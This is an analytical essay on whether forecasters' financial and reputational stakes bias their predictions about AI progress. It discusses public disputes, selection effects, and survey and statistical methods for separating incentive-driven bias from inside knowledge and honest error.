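# Empirical tests for incentive-driven bias in AI forecasts

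## AI forecasts and what the people who make them stand to gain

Predictions about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) influence where investors put their money, which laws governments consider and which careers people choose. Many people who make these predictions gain if others believe them. Some run or own AI companies, some live on grants for work on AI's dangers, and others sell books and newsletters that dispute the industry's promises. Data can partly show whether the prospect of gain distorts their predictions.

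On 31 August 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Musk owns a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models, like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). Two days later, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) replied that Musk had made much the same prediction in April 2024, for the end of 2025, and had been wrong. The 2024 prediction was that AI would be "smarter than any one human", which is a different and arguably vaguer test. Marcus wrote that Musk's projections go wrong "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction". Marcus has an interest too, since he has staked his public reputation on doubting such claims.

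### What counts as an AI forecast

An AI forecast is a statement about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it or what effects it will have, with a date or probability that others can check. Musk's post qualifies because anyone can check it at the end of 2027. Many statements that are treated as predictions don't qualify. For example, Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported for the news agency AFP that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said human-level AI "could come as early as 2026". That statement has a date but no probability, and no outcome could have proved it wrong.

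AI forecasts can be about capabilities, adoption or social effects. A capability forecast predicts what an AI system will be able to do, perhaps only inside the company that built it. An adoption forecast predicts how many people and firms will use AI, and for what. A social-effect forecast predicts consequences such as lost jobs, faster growth or catastrophe. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Forecasts of different kinds can be decades apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by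 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116. Careless answers may explain some of the gap. In its review *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours finds it odd that the date for "all occupations" is so much later than the date for "all tasks", since an occupation is made up of tasks.

Amodei separates forecasts of AI capability from forecasts of economic returns when Anthropic's own money is at risk. In the podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Fortune (2026) reported that he was less sure when the economic returns would follow, and that he gave this as his reason for spending more cautiously than competitors, since even a slight miscalculation could bankrupt the company. An optimistic date may help a company while investors believe it, but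 may ruin the company if its managers rely on it when buying computing capacity.

Many of the disputed forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions, the most demanding of which involves changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. 80,000 Hours considers the test used by the forecasting platform Metaculus too strict, because it includes robotics, and also too lax, because a system could pass without being able to do most remote office jobs.

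Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that vague definitions of AGI "primarily suit the economic arrangements" of the people trying to build it. Establishing this would require a case in which a company's definition changed along with its finances. Even without such a case, vagueness is a practical problem, because a forecaster who never defined AGI can later choose the meaning that makes the forecast correct. A forecast of AGI therefore needs to include a definition.

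### Stakes, misstatement and motivated belief

A stake is what a forecaster stands to gain or lose if others believe the forecast, such as shares, a salary, grants or book sales. Incentive-driven bias is the part of a forecast's error caused by the forecaster's stake. Suppose a chief executive predicts AGI for 2027 and it arrives in 2030. If an engineer with the same information but no stake would have predicted 2029, one year of the three-year error is an honest mistake and the incentive accounts for the other two.

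The bias takes two forms: strategic misstatement, which is saying something other than what one believes for gain, and motivated belief, which is sincerely believing what one benefits from believing. Critics have accused Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who argues that the AI boom is largely a sham, of both. The blogger Dan Luu's review *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* quotes two of them. Juho Snellman, a commenter who has checked some of Zitron's figures, used to attribute the mistakes to incompetence, but "given the bias in the errors" now sees "intentional deception". The security researcher Michał Zalewski describes something closer to motivated belief. In his account, a provocative stance wins attention, the attention rewards a stronger stance, and the writer ends up having to "self-radicalize" until the opinion has become a personal brand.

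Snellman's inference is shaky because a liar and a sincere partisan would both produce errors that all lean one way. A wager or a promise of anonymity might get a liar to reveal the better forecast they hold in private, but a sincere partisan has no better forecast to reveal.

Stakes can also affect the evidence that other forecasters use. Sarma and colleagues note that what outsiders know about AI's contribution to AI research comes largely from researchers at frontier companies, who have incentives to emphasise it, and that people with stakes in AI companies may try to move prices on prediction markets, where traders bet on future events. (They also disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting of their text, a conflict of interest that few earlier authors have had to declare.)

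### Who gains from which forecast

| Forecaster | Forecast that pays if others believe it | What the forecaster may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Companies raising money or hiring | Fast progress and wide adoption; sometimes great danger, as a sign of power | Investment, a higher share price, recruits |
| Established firms, and firms with a rival technical approach | Slow progress, or a stall in current methods | Customers and investors who stay |
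| Safety organisations | Severe harm, soon | Donations, grants, influence on policy |
| Professional sceptics | Stalled progress and poor returns | Subscribers, book sales, invitations to speak |
| Firms facing regulation | Little harm | Lighter rules and uninterrupted sales |

One company can appear in several rows, and the incentives in those rows don't all push its forecasts in the same direction. Real people have made the accusations below, but none of them is a finding.

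The most familiar charge is that companies predict fast progress to justify what they spend. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Barfield that businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* notes that the usual forecast of a few years is near enough to excite people and far enough away for most of them to forget the promise before the date arrives. Hiring is another motive. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies pursuing them. If so, a leader who spreads that optimism enlarges the pool of recruits.

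Some critics say that warnings of disaster can benefit the same companies. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress potential investors. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes another version, in which public fear leads to regulation, the leading companies influence the rules, and compliance becomes too expensive for newcomers to compete. Musk endorsed a theory of this kind in September 2026, calling a wave of alarm about AI a "psy op". Within two weeks of that remark, he was himself accused of self-interested forecasting.

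Forecasts of slow progress attract less suspicion, though it is easy to see how the people who make them could benefit too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) comes close to alleging this kind of bias when it mentions that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. That remark is about danger rather than timelines, and LeCun doubted current methods before the company existed. In early 2025, as chief AI scientist at Meta, he told AFP that scaling up large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Meta was building such models, so his statement if anything ran against his employer's interest. More than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also thought that scaling up current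 approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

Criticism of safety organisations intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Parker Thayer, another researcher, responded that the people who spread Coxon's posts belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. Ough reports that Thayer named two funders, Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which draws partly on the fortune of the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men are investors in Anthropic. Thayer saw a public-relations operation meant to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". But investors in Anthropic would lose a lot of money if regulation destroyed the AI industry, and Alexander points out that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars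 in shares by leaving.

Professional sceptics have an audience at stake. *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025) quotes a Wired profile that credits Zitron with more than 80,000 newsletter subscribers, a podcast in Spotify's top 20 technology shows, and a forthcoming book. He therefore has something to lose by changing his mind, but this does not establish that he would otherwise have changed it.

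Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, said in July 2025 that many people in big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly" even though they understood it. *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'* (Kumar, 2025) reported the remarks, in which he made an exception for Hassabis. Hinton is alleging strategic misstatement, which outsiders cannot verify because they cannot check what executives think in private. Fortune quoted him on a possible motive, that the companies were "lobbying to get less AI regulation".

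Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shows how readily both sides use this argument. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. That is a social-effect forecast with a date and an exact probability, although nobody would be left to score it if it were wrong. Huang opposes a rush to new AI laws, and Nvidia's market value has climbed with demand for AI. Yet he accused the leaders who warn of catastrophe of wanting relief from laws that already bind them, which is close to the motive his own critics might ascribe to him. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) notes that his position had hardened within weeks. Earlier he had said only that apocalyptic predictions lacked a grounding in science, and that companies should pause or pace their work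 if they felt out of control. Nvidia depended just as heavily on AI spending before the change as after it, so that stake cannot by itself explain the shift.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to trace the campaign against Coxon and his allies. He collected more than 10,000 posts on X, sorted them into nine lines of attack and found that each spiked right after the resignation. Much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded too, and writes that the accusation applies to the accusers as well as their targets. His data also include heavy posters with no known industry ties and a few people on the political left who dismiss the fears as industry hype, so people with no visible stake evidently reach the same conclusions as people with a large one.

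### Why a motive alone is no evidence of error

Learning that a forecaster has a stake should change how much a listener relies on the forecast, but it should not make the forecast evidence for its opposite. Suppose a forecaster with nothing to gain would announce "AGI within three years" with probability 0.8 if AGI really were that close, and 0.2 if it were not. A listener who starts at even odds should move to 80 per cent after hearing the announcement. If owning shares in an AI company raises the forecaster's two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.6, the same announcement justifies only 60 per cent. In the extreme case, the forecaster would make the announcement whatever the facts, and the listener should stay at 50 per cent but not go below it.

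A motive is also not enough to refute a forecast. Some people gain if the public believes Musk's date of 2027, and others gain if the public rejects it. If a motive were enough, both the prediction and its denial would be false, which is impossible because the date will turn out either right or wrong.

Having no stake does not make forecasters accurate either. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that company leaders want to promote their work and raise funds, but does not dismiss their views entirely, because they see the next generation of systems first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. AI researchers as a whole, many of them academics, underestimated progress. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code only around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

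Alexander goes further and calls the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly without company ties, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. This is good evidence that company leaders did not invent the fear to sell a product. It does not rule out the subtler possibility that people's sincere beliefs may have shifted after they acquired shares, leading them to predict earlier dates or sound more certain.

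Marcus points to forecasters' motives and also to their record of predicting progress too early. But an optimist who owns no shares could have the same record, and so could a group that optimists had chosen to join (a selection effect). Insiders may also name earlier dates because they have true information that outsiders lack. A test for incentive-driven bias therefore has to check whether forecasts change with the forecaster's financial stake once these other causes are ruled out. If they do, two people with the same information and the same earlier opinions, only one of whom holds shares, should name different dates, and a single forecaster's dates should shift after the shares are sold or the grant runs out. The shift could be towards faster or slower progress, depending on who is paying.

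## Separating incentives from selection, inside knowledge and honest error

Suppose a survey finds that employees of frontier AI companies, who own company shares, expect AGI six years earlier than academics do. The gap could come from the shares, from selection or from what the employees know. A simple model shows what it would take to tell these explanations apart.

### A model of a single forecast

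Treat a forecast as a year, such as 2035. It is then a sum of five terms:

forecast = public estimate + selection + inside knowledge + (b × stake) + noise

Each term after the public estimate is a number of years, negative if it makes the forecast earlier and positive if later.

The public estimate is the best date anyone could work out from published evidence. It is the same for everybody and can be wrong. If the evidence points to 2035 and AGI arrives in 2045, all forecasters share a ten-year error that comparing their forecasts won't reveal.

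The selection term is the part of a person's view that came before the job and made the job attractive, such as general optimism about technology. It stays with them when they change employers.

Inside knowledge is true information that outsiders lack. Sarma and colleagues list productivity figures, logs of code changes and analyses of the research process as examples of what AI companies keep private about AI's role in their own research. This information can move a forecast in either direction, since an engineer who has watched an expensive training run fail may predict a later date than the public would. On average, it should make forecasts more accurate.

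The stake can be measured in millions of dollars, positive for people who gain if others expect fast progress and negative for people who gain if others expect slow progress. The incentive coefficient, b, is the number of years by which each million shifts the forecast. If b is −0.5, an employee with $2 million in shares names a date one year too early, and a sceptic who stands to earn $2 million from a book predicting an AI crash names a date one year too late. If b is zero, money has no effect on the forecast. Status and political influence are harder to express in dollars. Because b may well differ between optimists and sceptics, a careful study would estimate it separately for each group.

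Noise covers everything else, including careless answers and honest differences of judgement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. The wording of a question can also change the answers substantially. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked a random half for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the other half for the probability that this would happen by certain years. Answers to the first version implied a wait of 17 years, and answers to the second implied 34. A survey that worded the question one way for company staff and another way for academics could therefore produce a large gap even if the two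 groups held the same views.

With identical questions and large groups, the public estimate cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's, and the noise nearly does. What remains is:

gap = difference in selection + difference in inside knowledge + (b × difference in stake)

A survey measures the gap and perhaps the stakes, which leaves one equation with three unknowns: b, selection and inside knowledge. Any value of b will fit if the other two account for the rest of the gap. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only reduces the noise. A gap of zero doesn't prove that incentives have no effect, either. Staff who know of unpublished setbacks might privately favour later dates than academics do, but their shares might bias their answers towards earlier dates, so that their average matches the academics' average.

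### A six-year gap without any incentive

A large gap can arise even when b is zero. In an invented example, 400 researchers have the same public evidence, which points to 2040. By temperament, 200 of them are optimists who say 2035 and 200 are pessimists who say 2045. Nobody has inside knowledge, and money influences nobody. Optimists find company work more exciting, so 160 of them join AI companies and 40 stay at universities. Among the pessimists the numbers are reversed. The company staff then give an average date of 2037, while the academics average 2043.

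If the company staff hold $1 million in shares on average and the academics hold none, an analyst who attributes the whole gap to the shares will conclude that b is −6, when its true value is zero. Data on stake size, job changes and outcomes could each help reveal the mistake.

Suppose half the company's staff hold $0.5 million in shares and half hold $1.5 million, purely because of when they were hired, and optimists are equally common in both halves. If b were −6, the smaller shareholders' forecasts would average 2040 and the larger shareholders' 2034. In this example, both groups average 2037. This check fails if employees can choose shares instead of salary, because optimists would choose more shares and reintroduce the selection effect.

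Now suppose the companies hire 20 of the 40 optimists who had stayed at universities. Each forecasts 2035 both before and after the move. If b were −6, receiving $1 million in new shares would have moved each forecast to 2029. The gap between the two groups still grows from six years to about seven, although nobody has changed their forecast.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether company staff knew more than academics. If AGI arrives in 2040, the staff have an average signed error of −3 years and the academics one of +3, so the staff show no sign of having known more. If it arrives in 2037, the staff will look perfectly informed, even if they had no information that the academics lacked. Ruling out such luck would take many resolved forecasts. Even then, early forecasts wouldn't distinguish financial incentives from an optimistic temperament, since both tend to make forecasts too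 early. Asking both groups about something in which neither has a stake, such as the date of the next crewed Moon landing, would help, because people who are optimistic about technology in general should be too early there as well.

### Are AI experts selected for optimism?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that studies AI forecasts, thinks something like this example has happened. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* starts from the premise that people's views on AI depend partly on what they know and partly on unrelated traits such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic AI researchers are more likely to work on AGI. Forecasts in this field also rest mostly on personal judgement rather than explicit procedures that would filter out such traits. It follows that experts will name earlier dates than randomly chosen people would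 if given the same knowledge.

This kind of selection can occur even when everyone is rational. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed mathematically that people who choose the option they think most likely to succeed will tend to choose one whose chances they have overestimated. Suppose a researcher can join one of two projects that will both succeed in 2040, and is equally likely to judge each five years too early or five years too late. If the researcher joins whichever looks closer to success, they will expect the chosen project to succeed in 2035 three times out of four. Their average forecast is 2037.5, two and a half years too early. With three projects to choose from, it is almost four years too early. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers failed to allow for this effect and were too optimistic about what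 they chose. The effect was stronger when there were more options and more uncertainty, and people choosing a career in AI research have many options and a lot of uncertainty.

To estimate the size of the selection bias, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* uses the MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) dataset of public predictions. In statements made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI is 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups as rough upper limits on the bias. These are about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and "another several decades" between AI researchers and outsiders. It assigns most of the bias to the experts because they are the smaller group, and losing a few optimists hardly changes the average of a large population.

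These estimates rest on very little data: 13 statements from AGI researchers since 2000, 16 from other AI researchers, and six each from futurists and others, spread over at least 12 years. AI Impacts also concedes that expertise could explain the differences, and lists self-serving bias among the other possible causes. The futurists' early dates suggest that technical knowledge isn't necessary for optimism, but futurists who sell books and lectures also have a financial stake.

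When Stuart Armstrong sorted the predictions in the same dataset by profession, 8% of those from AGI researchers were more than 75 years away, against 23% for other AI researchers and 50% for outsiders. A well-known 2012 paper by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded from this dataset that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which seemed to leave little difference for any of these explanations to account for. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016) traced that conclusion to a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column as showing whether the predictor was an expert, when it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala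 2012* (2016) confirmed the mistake, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the original finding in 2026.

Later surveys make a bias of several decades harder to believe. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the year by which machines were given a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The surveys were 14 months apart and drew on similar researchers, so a change in who enters the field can't account for the 13-year shift. Selection could still have made the whole field too optimistic in both years. But these researchers also expected AI to learn to write simple Python code years later than it did, whereas selection for optimism would tend to make forecasts too early.

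Comparisons with outsiders also suggest that selection bias among AI experts is small. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that these experts expect much faster progress than the general public does, but that their forecasts differ little from those of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Where the two groups disagree, the experts tend to expect more progress. Superforecasters did not choose a career in AI, so a large selection bias among experts should produce a large gap between the groups. However, many of the panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040, so the comparison could miss disagreement about the more distant future. AI Impacts was probably right about the direction of the bias, but its estimate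 of the size now looks too high.

Some group differences have no obvious connection with money. In the 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than other researchers did for when machines would outperform humans at every task. This gap is nearly twice the one in the invented example.

Selection can favour gloomy forecasts too. Among respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues point out that more thought may improve a forecast, but that worried people may also choose to think more. Similarly, staff at safety organisations may have been worried before they were paid to work there.

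Selection also affects whose forecasts reach the public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it, so a reader who collects predictions from these books will find only early ones. Surveys have a related problem. Grace and colleagues found that the share of industry workers among respondents was only 61% of their share among non-respondents. If the busiest or most secretive employees don't respond, a comparison between companies and universities may miss the people with the largest stakes.

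### Comparing forecasters with themselves

Researchers can remove much of the selection effect by following the same people over time. Using a method called fixed effects, they estimate a baseline for each forecaster and analyze only departures from it. An optimist who always predicts 2035 never departs from that baseline, so the optimism doesn't affect the result. Questions can have baselines too, which removes differences in how hard events are to predict.

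*Forecasting in a Polarized World* applies both ideas to financial analysts who predict company earnings. It compares two analysts who follow the same firm at the same time, only one of whom shares the chief executive's politics. It also compares one analyst's forecasts across firms whose chief executives support different parties. Analysts were more pessimistic, and less accurate, about firms whose chief executives had opposing politics. The first comparison holds the firm constant and the second holds the analyst constant, so neither a struggling firm nor a generally pessimistic analyst can explain this result.

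Comparing researchers' forecasts with their own earlier ones doesn't remove the effect of news that changes everyone's mind. Suppose 50 researchers leave universities for AI companies in 2023, receive shares, and lower their average forecast from 2045 to 2034. Over the same period, the average forecast of colleagues who stayed at universities falls from 2055 to 2046, because new AI systems impressed everyone. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the stayers' nine-year change from the movers' eleven-year change, leaving two years that might be due to the shares. Comparing the two groups only after the move would show a gap of 12 years, ten of which existed before anyone changed jobs.

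The method assumes that the movers' forecasts would have changed as much as the stayers' if the movers had stayed. That may be false, since optimists may react more strongly to an impressive new system. Analysts can check whether the two groups' forecasts changed by similar amounts in earlier surveys. The first survey should take place well before the move, because someone hoping for a job at an AI company may already have started to think like its employees.

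Even a perfect difference-in-differences does not separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of inside knowledge. New employees usually receive their shares and their access to unreleased systems at about the same time, so the two-year difference could come from either. People who leave and sell their shares offer a way to separate the two, because they lose their stake at once while their knowledge takes months to go out of date. Researchers can also use investment rounds that raise the value of employees' shares without changing what they know about the technology.

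All this requires repeated forecasts from the same people, which used to be rare. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey, which its authors believed was the first to return to earlier respondents. The researchers who had also answered in 2016 had hardly changed their forecasts of human-level AI. Murphy and colleagues run a monthly panel that collects forecasts far more often, and it would suit a test of incentives if they also recorded when members changed jobs or sold shares.

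### What changes in private

The coefficient b combines strategic misstatement and motivated belief, but a private forecast can separate them. Misstatement should shrink in an anonymous survey, where a false date brings no reward because nobody can trace it to the forecaster, but motivated belief should remain. In the earlier example, the chief executive publicly predicts AGI for 2027, while an engineer with the same information and no stake would say 2029. If the executive writes 2028 in the anonymous survey, one of the two years of bias is misstatement and the other is motivated belief.

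There is experimental evidence of motivated belief. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions that assign each team a side at random, so any difference in belief between the two sides had to come from the task of arguing. Debaters became more confident in their assigned position and shifted their beliefs about the facts towards it. The shift persisted after an hour of hearing arguments from both sides, and even when the payment for accurate answers was ten times higher. Such self-persuasion may help people convince others. In another experiment, described in *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), raising participants' confidence in their own performance made them more persuasive. A founder who has to convince investors every week might come to believe the pitch for the same reason, although founders argue their case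 for years rather than a weekend.

What people do with their own money can also reveal what they believe. To test whether mid-level managers who worked in mortgage securities had seen the American housing crash coming, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined their home purchases and sales. On average the managers neither timed the market nor acted cautiously between 2004 and 2006, and some groups bought housing aggressively. This is evidence against the managers having knowingly deceived others, but it can't show whether their jobs had made them optimistic or had attracted optimists. Stock analysts may be different. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) describes a tension between their often overoptimistic public recommendations and the useful information they give fund managers in private.

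Anonymity is an imperfect test because employees who answer an anonymous survey know that investors may read the published average, so they still have some reason to slant their answers. If the gap shrinks under anonymity, that is good evidence of misstatement, but misstatement remains possible, though less likely, if it doesn't.

The table shows what each explanation predicts when people with a stake in fast progress forecast earlier dates than people without one. For people who gain from slow progress, "early" and "late" are swapped.

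| Explanation | Anonymity | Larger stakes | Job changes | Wagers | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Gap stays | No effect among people who held the same views before | Early dates precede the move and don't shift after it | Forecasters back their stated dates | Errors lean early, perhaps even on topics where they have no stake |
| Inside knowledge | Gap stays | No effect among people with the same access | Dates shift after joining; the advantage fades slowly after leaving | Forecasters back their stated dates and tend to win | Smaller errors than outsiders make |
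| Strategic misstatement | Gap shrinks | Gap grows | Dates shift on joining and shift back once the stake ends | Forecasters decline, or bet on later dates | Errors lean early, more so with larger stakes |
| Motivated belief | Gap stays | Gap grows | Dates shift after joining and may stay early after the stake ends | Forecasters back their stated dates and tend to lose | Errors lean early, more so with larger stakes |
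| Honest error | No consistent change | No effect | No consistent shift | Forecasters back their stated dates | Errors have no link with the stake |

If company staff still predict early dates for AI milestones in an anonymous survey and will bet on them, they probably believe what they say. They may believe it because of what they have seen at work, because owning shares has influenced them, or because they were already optimists when they applied for the job. Forecasts they made before they joined could identify those who were already optimists. To distinguish the effect of inside knowledge from that of owning shares, researchers would also need variation in the staff's financial stakes, or enough resolved forecasts to see whether the staff were more accurate than outsiders.

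## Comparing forecasts by employer

The simplest test for bias among people who work for AI companies is to ask them and outsiders the same questions and compare the answers. A gap would not prove bias, since selection and inside knowledge could also cause one. A survey can also miss a real bias if it includes too few of the people who have the most to gain.

The best evidence of this kind comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that Murphy and colleagues started in June 2025. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The four expert groups gave such similar forecasts that Murphy and colleagues questioned the popular idea that employees of AI companies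 are unusually optimistic. They may be right, but their panel had little chance of detecting a moderate bias among the staff of frontier AI companies.

### Choosing the people and the questions

Murphy and colleagues looked for industry experts among contributors to frontier models and employees of AI companies that had raised large sums. They found computer scientists through citations and conference papers, economists mostly through research on AI and technology, and policy researchers through think tanks. Most earlier surveys, including those by Grace and colleagues, invited researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, a method that misses company employees who don't publish.

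Even when the list of invitees is good, the people who respond may not be representative of it. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than nonrespondents, and both traits were associated with predicting earlier dates for human-level AI. In LEAP, staff of top AI labs (the ten labs behind the 20 models trained with the most computing power) made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

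Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving lab employees more weight, so that they counted for 16% of the result. The panel's overall forecasts hardly changed. But weighting assumes that the lab employees who answered think like the ones who didn't, which may not hold if those with the most shares or the strictest confidentiality rules did not take part. Murphy and colleagues also did not apply the weights in the statistical tests comparing groups.

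People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI's dangers, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. If many of these respondents work in policy and expect fast progress, they could bring the policy group's forecasts closer to the industry group's and hide an industry bias. Reweighting to correct for this overrepresentation didn't change the overall forecasts much either. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), one of the funders that Thayer accused of backing the campaign for AI regulation, helped pay for the survey.

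Every panellist sees the same question, background figures and rules for deciding the outcome. One question asks what percentage of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. Panellists give a central forecast, which they think the actual figure is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and usually a low and a high forecast. Identical wording avoids the gap that Grace and colleagues found between answers to two versions of one question.

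Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win accuracy prizes under a scoring rule that pays best when they report what they believe. Murphy and colleagues also quote panellists without naming them. These conditions give experts much less reason to misstate their views strategically, so the test is mainly useful for detecting motivated belief. If an employee promoted the company in public but answered the survey candidly, the LEAP data would not show the difference.

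Murphy and colleagues grouped panellists by current employer, so a computer scientist whom they invited because of an academic paper, but who now works at an AI lab, counts as industry. That is the right choice for testing whether people's stakes bias their forecasts, but the groups are broad. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other major AI developers or heavily funded AI companies, or had contributed to leading models. The remaining 35 had joined the panel by other routes.

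The policy group is even more mixed. It includes staff of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI; the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of the AI industry; and the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation. If these employers' interests bias their staff in opposite directions, the resulting errors could cancel out in the group's average.

### Thirty-two differences in 408 comparisons

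Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups on 68 forecasts, which came from 14 questions with several dates and percentiles each. They used only questions on which one direction clearly meant more AI progress. Comparing all six pairs of groups on every forecast took 408 Mann-Whitney tests. This test ranks the answers of both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher, so an absurdly high answer has no more influence than any other answer at the top of the ranking.

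At the usual 5% threshold, two groups with identical views will appear to differ one time in 20, so chance alone should produce about 20 differences in 408 comparisons. Murphy and colleagues found 32, or 7.8%, and described this as similar to what chance would produce. If the comparisons were independent, that description would understate the excess, because the number of false positives would have a standard deviation of 4.4 and would reach 32 only about 1% of the time.

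But the comparisons are far from independent. Someone who gives a high central forecast for self-driving cars will usually give high forecasts at the other percentiles too. An unusually optimistic set of economists would affect three of the six pairs. In the published comparison between experts and superforecasters, the differences were clustered: the two groups differed on all six forecasts about self-driving cars, while on drugs discovered with AI they differed on all three forecasts for 2040 and none of the six for earlier years.

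Clustering doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes the number more variable. If all the forecasts on a question rose and fell together, there would be only 84 separate comparisons, each counted about five times, and the standard deviation would be almost 10. A count of 32 would then be little more than one standard deviation above the expected 20, which is unremarkable. The actual clustering is somewhere between this extreme and full independence, so the result is weak evidence either way.

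A permutation test would give a clearer answer. An analyst would shuffle the group labels among the 339 experts, keeping each person's answers together, and count the significant differences. Repeating this 10,000 times would show how often chance produces 32 or more significant differences, however the answers are correlated. The cruder Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to about 0.01% here. It prevents nearly all false alarms but would also miss most real differences of moderate size.

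A study designed to detect incentive-driven bias could avoid the problem by combining each panellist's answers into one score for expected progress and making a single comparison, between frontier company staff and everyone else. The total of 32 differences doesn't show which groups differed, or in which direction. Half of the 408 comparisons involve the industry group. If industry had expected faster progress in all 32 cases, it would have differed in 16% of its comparisons, always in the direction that favours AI companies. If the differences were between economists and policy researchers, they would have no bearing on whether incentives bias industry forecasts.

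Experts differed from people outside the field on many more forecasts. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and more in 21%. Superforecasters predicted less progress than the experts in 26% and more in 4%. The median superforecaster expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 20% for the median expert. Superforecasters were more optimistic about drugs discovered with AI. They expected these drugs to bring in 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

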